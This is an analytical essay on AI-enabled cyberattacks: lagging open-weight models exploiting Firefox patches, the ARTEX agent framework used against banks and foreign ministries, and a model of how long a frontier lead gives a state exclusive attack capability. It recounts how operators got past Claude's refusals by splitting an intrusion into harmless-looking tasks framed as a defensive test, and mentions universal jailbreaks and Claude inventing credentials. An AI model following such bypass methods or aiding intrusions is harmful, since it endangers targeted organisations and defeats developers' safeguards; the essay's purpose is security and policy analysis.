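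The US government did not automatically share Anthropic's lead. Anthropic briefed the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Commerce Department, but a company official would not tell Axios whether it had briefed the Pentagon, which had been feuding with Anthropic for months and had banned the company. Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* noted that the department could use OpenAI's upcoming model instead, but called relying on OpenAI to keep up a poor national security strategy. From April to July, OpenAI's public models were weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. Unless OpenAI shared an unreleased model, a department limited to OpenAI's models would have missed the first three months of the American lead.

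Anthropic also publicly described what its model could do. A government that kept such a model secret would give rivals less reason to hurry, and its lead might last longer. Secrecy would have made little difference to OpenAI, which was already close behind.

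## What lagging models do against real software and networks

A lead at the frontier protects a target only if an attacker needs a frontier model to break in. In autumn 2026, attackers used models months behind the frontier to break into banks and foreign ministries, and researchers used one to steal files through up-to-date copies of Firefox. An attacker can also avoid the lag by using a closed-weight model through a false or resold account.

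### Exploits built from published fixes

Software makers often publish a security fix before their users receive it, a delay researchers call the patch gap. Mozilla, for example, adds fixes to Firefox's public source code, describes them as ordinary improvements, and ships them in a later release. Someone who recognises a security fix can work out the flaw behind it while users are still running the vulnerable version.

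Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. In October, Barry put that model six to seven months behind the frontier. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the set-up. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model the browser, some simple tools and all the information that was public by release day. They told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have, then left it to work out which code changes concerned security, choose the flaws and plan the attack. To succeed, it had to build a web page that, as soon as it loaded, read a file on the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker.

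GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. In one attempt it became able to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It then added more stages, diagnosing crashes and dropping approaches that failed, until the page worked.

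GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, which suggests a high success rate, since a method that worked on 60% of versions would do this only about 5% of the time. But the versions were not independent, because three were small updates to the other three. Successes were also counted by version, so they don't show how often a single attempt works. All the attacks on the most recent versions used an unpublished flaw as well as a recently fixed one. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so GLM-5.3 might do worse against later versions.

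The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. That comes to about $17,000 for each version, though an attacker who kept going could spread the preparation cost over many more. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after Epoch AI spent a similar amount on them. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

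Claude Mythos Preview seems to have done worse on a similar task. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, or 44%. But Anthropic scored each patch separately, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes waiting for a release. If a release leaves five fixes exposed and a model has a 44% chance of exploiting each, it will exploit at least one 95% of the time. A weaker model with a 25% chance for each fix will succeed 76% of the time, or 94% if there are ten fixes. An attacker who needs only one working exploit therefore loses less by using a lagging model than its scores suggest.

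Defenders with frontier models can make a weaker attacker's work easier, because every flaw they find and fix in public code, as Glasswing's partners do, gives him a hint about where to look. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a fix published just after one release may not reach users for seven days. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would then have five days to use it, and longer against people who update late. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

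Closed source code may not protect software for long. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows without the source code, and the model built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on this task.

### Cheap models against banks and ministries

Much of the autumn's hacking required no new exploits. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 that directs a team of AI agents through a whole intrusion. It was meant for authorised security tests and works with whichever model its operator chooses. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, attackers have used it since at least August, within weeks of its release.

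Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike linked the campaign to ARTEX, an AI-driven program, in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike had recovered the program's settings and session records from the attackers' machines. Vehent reports that the main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month.

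The attackers got in through a service for checking loan applications and a mobile system for employees. Both had an old kind of flaw that let a user see other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. CrowdStrike thinks the suspect may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

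Groups linked to the Chinese state have also used ARTEX. Vehent cites a Microsoft report that a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 took over an application trusted by many companies and used ARTEX to enter their cloud accounts. In several cases the group had privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

CrowdStrike describes another such group, Vapor Panda, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, extensively breached the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. It notes that the attribution is CrowdStrike's own and cites no confirmation from a government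 or victim. If CrowdStrike is right, a state-linked group used a model well behind the frontier to help it break into foreign ministries.

Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX for attacks. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. ARTEX kept spreading after the code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a later count of 8,427 exposed control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and professional testers.

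### The official warnings

On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a report on attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers had combined freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed-weight models. The NCSC said the frameworks search exhaustively, learn quickly from failures and run cheaply at scale, but are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now.

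The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. (The bureau now writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, so its warning doesn't show how much attacks have increased.

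Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain by October, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. Much of their workload came from a flood of newly disclosed critical flaws in software such as GitLab, which led people to call the month "Black October". Responders have to deal with a serious flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, so their workload is a poor measure of attacks.

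### Whether open models caused the rise

The evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose is fairly good, since it comes from agencies in two countries and from several security companies. But part of the recorded rise could be due to investigators getting better at recognizing these attacks. The FBI lists the word "artex" in network traffic as one sign of an attack, and investigators will count attacks that leave such clear signs sooner than those that don't.

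It is harder to show that open-weight models caused the rise. ARTEX came out in July, GLM-5.3's weights followed on 28 August, and the NCSC saw attacks increase from September. Either release could explain that timing. The FBI's August date suggests that attackers were using ARTEX before they could download GLM-5.3, so they probably used other models in the earliest attacks.

Investigators can name the model only when they recover the attackers' files or records, and even then the evidence is mixed. The South Korean operation used two open-weight models alongside Grok 4.6. The suspect also used Claude Code, but that does not prove he had access to Claude, because Claude Code can run other companies' models. Z.ai, for example, used it to test GLM-5.3.

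An attacker who uses an open-weight model may rent it from a hosting company. The low price then helps him, but the company can still watch his requests and close his account. Vehent cites a clearer example of an attack that depended on open weights. Google's threat researchers saw a China-linked group run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victims' machines did the computing, so there was no account for a model provider to close.

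Without open-weight models, some attackers would have bought resold access to closed ones, so open-weight models have probably caused less of the rise than their share of the attacks suggests. The cases do show that open-weight models make attacks cheap and some attackers much harder to cut off.

### Using the frontier model through an account

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a spying campaign had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but the group had used it anyway instead of waiting for a rival to catch up.

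The operators chose the targets and built a system in which Claude inspected networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Vehent gives Anthropic's estimate that the campaign ran roughly 80 to 90% autonomously. People stepped in for a few important decisions on each target and had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery.

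Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the campaign, because the operators split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was helping a security company with a defensive test. Monitoring worked better. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations, but by then the group had broken into some of them.

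AISI found that the open-weight models of that period were six to ten months behind the frontier. The group avoided that delay by using Claude, for as long as its accounts lasted. An attacker therefore has to wait only until an open-weight model can do the job or until he gets an account with a closed-weight model that will do it, whichever comes first.

How useful an account is to an attacker depends on the model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks. But another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strict filters at one company therefore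 do not stop an attacker who can buy access to a comparable model with weaker safeguards from another.

GLM-5.3 has few safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed them in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI had a similar experience. Epoch AI presented its Firefox attacks as a security exercise. GLM-5.3 did not refuse, and no company hosting it objected.

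When a company restricts a model to selected partners, outsiders can't download it or sign up for it with a false account. An outsider who wanted Mythos Preview in April would have had to gain access through one of the partners or through Anthropic. A state that attacks through an American company's service also risks revealing its targets and methods to that company, so it may prefer to run an older model on its own machines for the operations it most wants to keep secret.

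### The case for a calmer reading

Much of the case against alarm appears in the official warnings. According to Martin, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but thinks AI is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

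On 3 November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks. Both statements can be true, because attackers can exploit old flaws more often while leaving most new ones alone.

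The officials' observation is only somewhat reassuring, because attackers may still exploit the newly discovered flaws later. Counts of exploited flaws can also miss attacks like those on the South Korean banks, since public vulnerability lists cover widely used products and seldom include mistakes in one bank's own software.

Lambert went further than the agencies in an earlier post, written before the disclosure of new flaws sped up in October. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached about the same level and its weights had been public for more than a month, but he saw little sign that much had changed. He thought the people who had warned of a disaster had made a testable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

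On 30 October Lambert largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works, at considerable cost. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and thought only the first was happening. He pointed out that even the Firefox exploit is one of several steps in an attack, because the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

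The warnings in November and December describe more attacks but no infrastructure collapse, which fits Lambert's revised view. His claim about April is harder to support. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, and defenders had used that time to find thousands of serious flaws and fix some of them. A leak in April would have given attackers a slightly stronger model before any of that work was done. The delay may therefore partly explain the limited damage in September and October.

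## How many months of exclusive advantage the lag could give

A state that wants to attack a rival cannot use the whole of a capability lag. Preparation takes up part of it, and the rival's government may have a comparable model before the public does. The exclusive window is the time that remains, when one side could use a capability that the other lacks.

### From a lag to a window

In months, the window is

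W = L + h − k − p

- L is the published lag, from the leader's release to the rival's.
- h is the leader's head start, the time it had the model before releasing it.
- k is the rival's head start over its own public release, including any stronger model it keeps secret.
- p is the preparation that the leading state can begin only once it has the model.

If the result is negative, there is no window.

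The head start h counts only if the state can use the model as soon as the company has it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before it announced the model. A defence ministry that received it on announcement day would have had an h of zero, and one that received it a month later, an h of minus one month. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises governments to set up a framework in advance for decisions about AI-driven attacks. Its advice concerns defence, but a government planning an attack also loses part of its window if it waits until the model arrives to debate who may use it.

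The preparation time p leaves out anything the state could have done earlier. Spies can break into a network and engineers can study a power station years before the model exists.

The formula also assumes that the window closes once the rival has a comparable model. This somewhat understates the leader's advantage, because the rival still needs time to find and fix its own flaws and, if it wants to retaliate in kind, to prepare an attack. If both sides need the same time to prepare, those times cancel and the leader can strike L + h − k months before the rival.

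### How long states have taken to prepare an attack

Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage by software, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The United States and Israel reportedly ran the operation. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) cites the journalist David Sanger's account that the American effort began in 2006. Security researchers discovered the code in 2010.

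Max Smeets, who studies military hacking at ETH Zurich, describes the preparation for the attack on Natanz in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. The attackers first mapped the site's equipment. They then built a copy, using centrifuges that had belonged to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and tested their code on it repeatedly. The team needed nuclear scientists as well as hackers.

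Stuxnet also needed time to work. It destroyed centrifuges at seemingly random moments, so many Iranian scientists blamed themselves for the failures, and some lost their jobs. A state that had to finish before its lead ended could not work this slowly.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 took less time to prepare, but still many months, according to an account that Smeets quotes. The hackers studied the networks and stole operators' passwords before they switched off almost 60 substations. More than 230,000 people lost power, but only for several hours.

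Most hacking is much easier than attacking a particular target at a set time. Smeets illustrates the difference with stealing a handbag from a car. A thief who will take any bag needs a hammer and a quiet street. Wiping some company's computers at some point is like this. A thief who must take one particular bag from a particular moving car at two o'clock needs to know where the car will be and how to reach it, and disabling a radar minutes before an air raid is similar.

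Writing the exploits has usually been a small part of a major operation. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group referred to as BUSBY, dating from 2002 to 2016. Zero-day exploits use flaws for which the software's maker has not published a fix. Once a researcher had found a usable flaw, the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. Nearly a third took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days.

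Stuxnet relied on four zero-day flaws in Microsoft software. At the median pace, one person would have needed about three months to write the four exploits one after another, far less than the years the programme lasted.

### Which steps AI shortens

AI has already made exploit-writing much faster. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours for each Firefox attack, compared with a median of 22 days in the RAND data. The targets differ, and GLM-5.3 had published fixes to guide it, but a change from weeks to days is plausible for many flaws. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws within weeks, which suggests that AI has made finding them faster too.

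These savings matter less when other work takes up most of the preparation. Suppose an operation needs 12 months of preparation, including three to find software flaws and write exploits. If AI does that part ten times as fast, preparation still takes 9.3 months. It falls to 4.8 months only if AI also halves the time needed for everything else.

Gaining access can be fast when the target is online. One group using the attack program ARTEX had privileged access to some targets' cloud accounts less than three hours after choosing those targets. A weapons plant with no internet connection is harder to get into, because somebody may have to carry the code inside or plant it in equipment on its way there, and the attacker would still have to recruit that person even with a better model.

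AI could help an attacker learn about an industrial target, for example by reading stolen manuals or writing a simulation of the plant. Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range in three of ten attempts, so models already have some skill with such systems. But the attacker must still find out which devices a particular plant uses and how its staff set them up. Smeets notes that Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, got better at attacking Ukraine's grid by working inside it over several years.

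Testing is probably the hardest step to speed up. Code can run faster on a better computer, but a centrifuge takes just as long to break, and a copy of the target may differ from the real one in an important detail. Smeets stresses that operations fail at every stage, from getting in to producing the intended effect. A government can skip much of the testing if it will accept a one-in-three chance of failure, but not if it is planning an air raid around the result.

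Sulmeyer (2026) comes to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*. He argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict the results, had to follow complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to expand what these operations can achieve, mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. A country with few skilled hackers would therefore gain more from AI than one whose main difficulty is predicting what an attack will do.

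### Three scenarios

The scenarios below all use a lag (L) of 5 months, roughly the time from the release of Claude Mythos 5 to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. They also assume that the leading government had the model for 42 days before its release, a head start (h) of 1.4 months. A rival with no head start of its own is then 6.4 months behind.

The preparation times used here are one month, three months and a year. They are illustrative, chosen with the RAND data and the Ukrainian attack in mind. One month might be enough to break into an ordinary network. Three months might be enough to attack a system that the state has already entered and studied, if the attack needs only new exploits and some tests. A year represents the time needed to prepare sabotage of an unfamiliar industrial site.

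In *Scenario A*, the rival's government is limited to open weights. It has no model until somebody posts one for download, so k is zero. If an operation takes three months to prepare, the window is 3.4 months. AISI's range of four to seven months for L would give a window of 2.4 to 5.4 months. This scenario fits a state without a strong AI industry but fits China poorly, because Chinese companies have their models before they publish them.

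*Scenario B: a rival with a better secret model.* Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a rough idea of how large k could be. Moonshot AI offered the model as a service 13 days before releasing the weights. It also had a version that was better at hacking, perhaps three to five weeks ahead of the released one. If Moonshot had the finished model for another 42 days before launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, k would be 2.5 to 3 months. If k is three months, the capability lead shrinks to 3.4 months, and an operation that takes three months to prepare has a window of 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

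The secret model could also be much better than this. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments either predict that China will develop capabilities like those of the newest frontier models within slightly less than a year or suggest that it already has them. If China already has them, k is at least 6.4 months and the window is zero even for an attack that needs no preparation.

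*Scenario C: a rival that steals the leader's weights.* The lag no longer matters once the thief has the file and can run it. Let s be the number of months from the day the leader first has the model to the day the rival gets a stolen copy working. If that happens before the rival would have caught up by itself, the window is

W = s − p

If the rival obtains the model by theft after two months, an operation that takes one month to prepare has one month of exclusive advantage left, and one that takes three months has none.

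| Scenario | Capability lead | Window if p = 1 month | Window if p = 3 months | Window if p = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights only | 6.4 months | 5.4 months | 3.4 months | 0 |
| B: secret model, k = 3 | 3.4 months | 2.4 months | 0.4 months | 0 |
| C: stolen weights, s = 2 | 2 months | 1 month | 0 | 0 |

The window closes when k + p reaches 6.4 months in the first two scenarios, or when p reaches s in the third. An operation that needs a year of preparation never fits within the window. A short lead is therefore worth most to a state that already has access to its targets and knows them well, because the new model can supply the missing exploits.

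Even scenario A's window may be too long once the leader sells the model to the public, because a rival can then use it through false or resold accounts, as the group that misused Claude Code did in 2025. If the model's safeguards do not stop the rival, the leader has only its 1.4-month head start, and a month of preparation reduces the window to 12 days. To keep the longer window, the leader has to restrict access to the model for as long as the lag lasts.

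### What theft would involve

Stealing a model means copying its file of weights. The sizes of the leading closed-weight models are not public, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A connection of 100 megabits a second could move that much data in 2.6 days. A thief could finish within a week of getting in, though a careful company might notice such a large transfer. An employee with the right access could copy the file without sending it over the network.

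*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats patching known flaws in an AI developer's computers as a fairly manageable task. Insider threats are harder to deal with, and strict security slows down the company's own researchers.

An undetected theft would do more damage than one the leader discovers. The leading government might plan for a lead of 6.4 months when it had only two. Meanwhile, the rival could run the stolen model on its own software and find many of the flaws the leader intended to use.

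The formula doesn't account for theft. Each month a company holds back its model adds to h, but also gives thieves another month to steal it. Delaying release lengthens the window only if the company can protect the model file.

### Why months can mislead

The same number of months can stand for a small or a large difference in ability. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every D months, a lead of m months makes the leader's horizon longer than the rival's by a factor of

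2^(m/D)

AISI's revision of D for cyber tasks, from eight months to 4.7, makes every lead look larger:

| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

The factor of 2.4 compares the length of the tasks the two models can do, not the number of targets they can break into. Suppose the leader's model succeeds half the time at some task, and a model's odds of success fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the task doubles in length. The rival's model, with a horizon 2.4 times shorter, would succeed about 22% of the time. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 53% of the time. A six-month lead would then help little against a target that allows repeated attempts, but quite a lot against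 one where the first failure raises the alarm.

When progress comes in jumps, a short lead can be far more valuable than the average trend suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra, available about three months later, solved it in every run that finished. Against a network like that one, a three-month lead was the difference between no success and near-certain success. The same lead would have made no difference against the South Korean banks, because attackers breached them using cheap models.

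A lead is useful only against targets whose difficulty lies between the two sides' abilities. Military planners would need to know how many valuable targets fall into that band. No published test measures this, because testers build simulated networks to compare models and do not sample a rival's real ones.

### What can outlast the window

Access gained during the window can remain useful after the rival catches up. Ablon and Bogart distinguish an exploit, which gets an attacker into a system, from an implant, which keeps the attacker there. Fixing the original flaw does not remove an implant that is already in place. In the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security clearance files of millions of people, according to Just Security. Those files are still useful to China, even if the intruders have since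 lost their access.

A state can also stockpile flaws. In the RAND data, exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered (uncertainty range 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Outsiders typically found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile's flaws within a year and under 1% within 90 days. At those rates, an arsenal built during a window of a few months would have survived almost intact until long after the window closed.

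Those rates date from when people searched for the flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that few flaws overlapped partly because private exploit developers looked for different flaws, and used different methods, from the researchers who published theirs. That explanation would no longer hold if both sides used similar models to search the same code. The case of curl also suggests that AI tools would find more of the same flaws, since Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI tools had already found those that Mythos Preview would have found there.

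A simple calculation shows how much the rate of discovery matters. If exploits die at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, the number left out of 100 is:

| Rate of loss | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2002–2016 | 93 | 87 |
| Five times as fast | 70 | 48 |
| Ten times as fast | 48 | 23 |

The fivefold case roughly matches the rise in the number of serious flaws that large vendors published each month, from the period before Glasswing to July 2026. That is a crude guide, because more published flaws do not mean that defenders are finding the particular ones in a rival's stockpile. The first row implies a loss of 13% in the first year, which is somewhat pessimistic compared with the study's own figure for rediscovery.

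A state can lose much of its stockpile and still have a working exploit. If it has five independent exploits for the same system and each has a 48% chance of surviving, there is a 96% chance that at least one survives. But flaws of the same kind in the same program are not independent when a new model can find them all in one search.

The rival can start shrinking the leader's stockpile of flaws before it catches up, because models some months behind the frontier are already good at finding flaws. For six months, the leader might be the only one able to turn certain flaws into weapons while the rival's engineers are busy fixing them.

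A state can also lose its access to networks, because the rival can use its own AI to search for intruders. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts a short period that favours attackers, followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. It argues that AI is good at recognising patterns, which helps it detect intrusions, and that large organisations and security companies have the most training data. If this is right, a state that breaks into many networks while it is ahead would probably lose access to some of them later, starting with the best-defended.

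Smeets calls offensive cyber capabilities "transitory", so a state has to keep renewing them. This is most expensive for attacks on military systems, because a state that wants to respond wherever its adversary moves needs a separate capability for each possible theatre. A brief lead could help a state build such an arsenal, but it would not cover the cost of maintaining it.

### Whether a lead could disarm a rival

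The strongest claims for a lead in AI concern a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told the US Senate that advanced AI might allow "a splendid first cyber strike". An AI system would find and exploit flaws so well that it completely disabled the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack, though it would not affect the enemy's missiles. His testimony draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd.

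Mitre asks the senators to imagine a laboratory whose model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. That labour would be ideal for searching code, which many copies of a model can do in parallel. It would help less with a test that has to run on real equipment for a month. Mitre regards the wonder weapon as only one of five problems, and he cites historical work suggesting that adopting a new technology well has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first.

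Hendrycks and colleagues also don't claim that a cyberweapon could disarm a nuclear power. They divide possible superweapons into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might lead to one by speeding up all military research. Their examples include sensors that find submarines and defences that stop missiles.

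Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a broader weapon that could also disable an enemy's command and control, and grants that superintelligence might produce one. This matters for nuclear deterrence because a government can't use its missiles if it can't order their launch. The attacker would need access to some of the most closely guarded systems in the world, and confidence that every backup channel would fail at once.

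Some doubt that any government would take that gamble. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain that deterrence rests on the ability to strike back after an attack. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, says they consider even a 95% effective first strike a massive gamble. Such a strike would leave an enemy with 20 of its 400 warheads. But they accept that very fast progress in AI could open periods of vulnerability before the other side adapts.

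The attacker also can't rehearse against the enemy's real command system, which makes the gamble worse, because even a model that seemed certain to succeed would leave its owner unsure. AI does less to reduce that uncertainty than to make up for a shortage of hackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists fleeting superiority and states' ability to rebuild their capabilities quickly among the features of cyber conflict. A splendid first cyber strike would therefore have to achieve its purpose before the victim recovered.

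Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies with an argument that depends little on hacking. He thinks a nation with a large AI lead might be able to carry out a disarming nuclear strike by the mid-2030s because AI would make military hardware much cheaper. Today, stopping a $1 million missile might take a $10 million interceptor, so an attacker can add missiles faster than a defender can afford to stop them. If automated design cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the advantage would shift to the defender. The leader could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

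Launch-on-warning systems let a country fire its missiles before an incoming strike lands. Pimpale considers it unlikely that anyone could hack these systems outright, but he thinks flaws of the kind Mythos found could delay them or make their operators doubt what they see.

Pimpale's scenario needs a much longer lead than any that testers have measured in cyber. Satellites and interceptors take years to build and launch, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation only in 2028. If a project takes five years and the rival's AI is six months behind, the rival can start using equally good design tools when the leader is a tenth of the way through. To stay decisively ahead, the leader would need factories and launch sites that the rival could not match, or a lag that grew to several years, which could happen if AI sped up the leader's research enough.

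### Uses that fit within a few months

A short window is better suited to supporting an attack by conventional forces. In September 2007, Israeli jets bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria while the Syrian air defence system falsely showed an empty sky. The deception had to last only as long as the raid. Smeets uses the case to show how one cyber operation can make conventional forces far more effective, but with disastrous results if it fails.

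*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026. A state that already planned such an operation could use a few months' lead in AI to find a better way into one radar or communications network, and it would not need to disarm anyone to benefit.

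Prepared attacks on civilian infrastructure might fit as well. Smeets describes Nitro Zeus, an American plan to damage infrastructure across Iran if nuclear negotiations failed. The United States never carried it out, so outsiders can't know how well it would have worked. Even people with access to secret information disagree about how well cyber operations work. After an American cyber campaign against the Islamic State's propaganda, some generals judged them highly effective, while Ash Carter, the former defence secretary, found them disappointing.

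A short lead could also cause trouble without being used. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if they fear the project will give the rival dominance. Mitre warns that what governments believe about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as whether the advantage exists. A government that expects to catch up in six months has a good reason to wait, but much less reason if it believes its opponent will attack before then or the opponent's AI will keep lengthening the lag.
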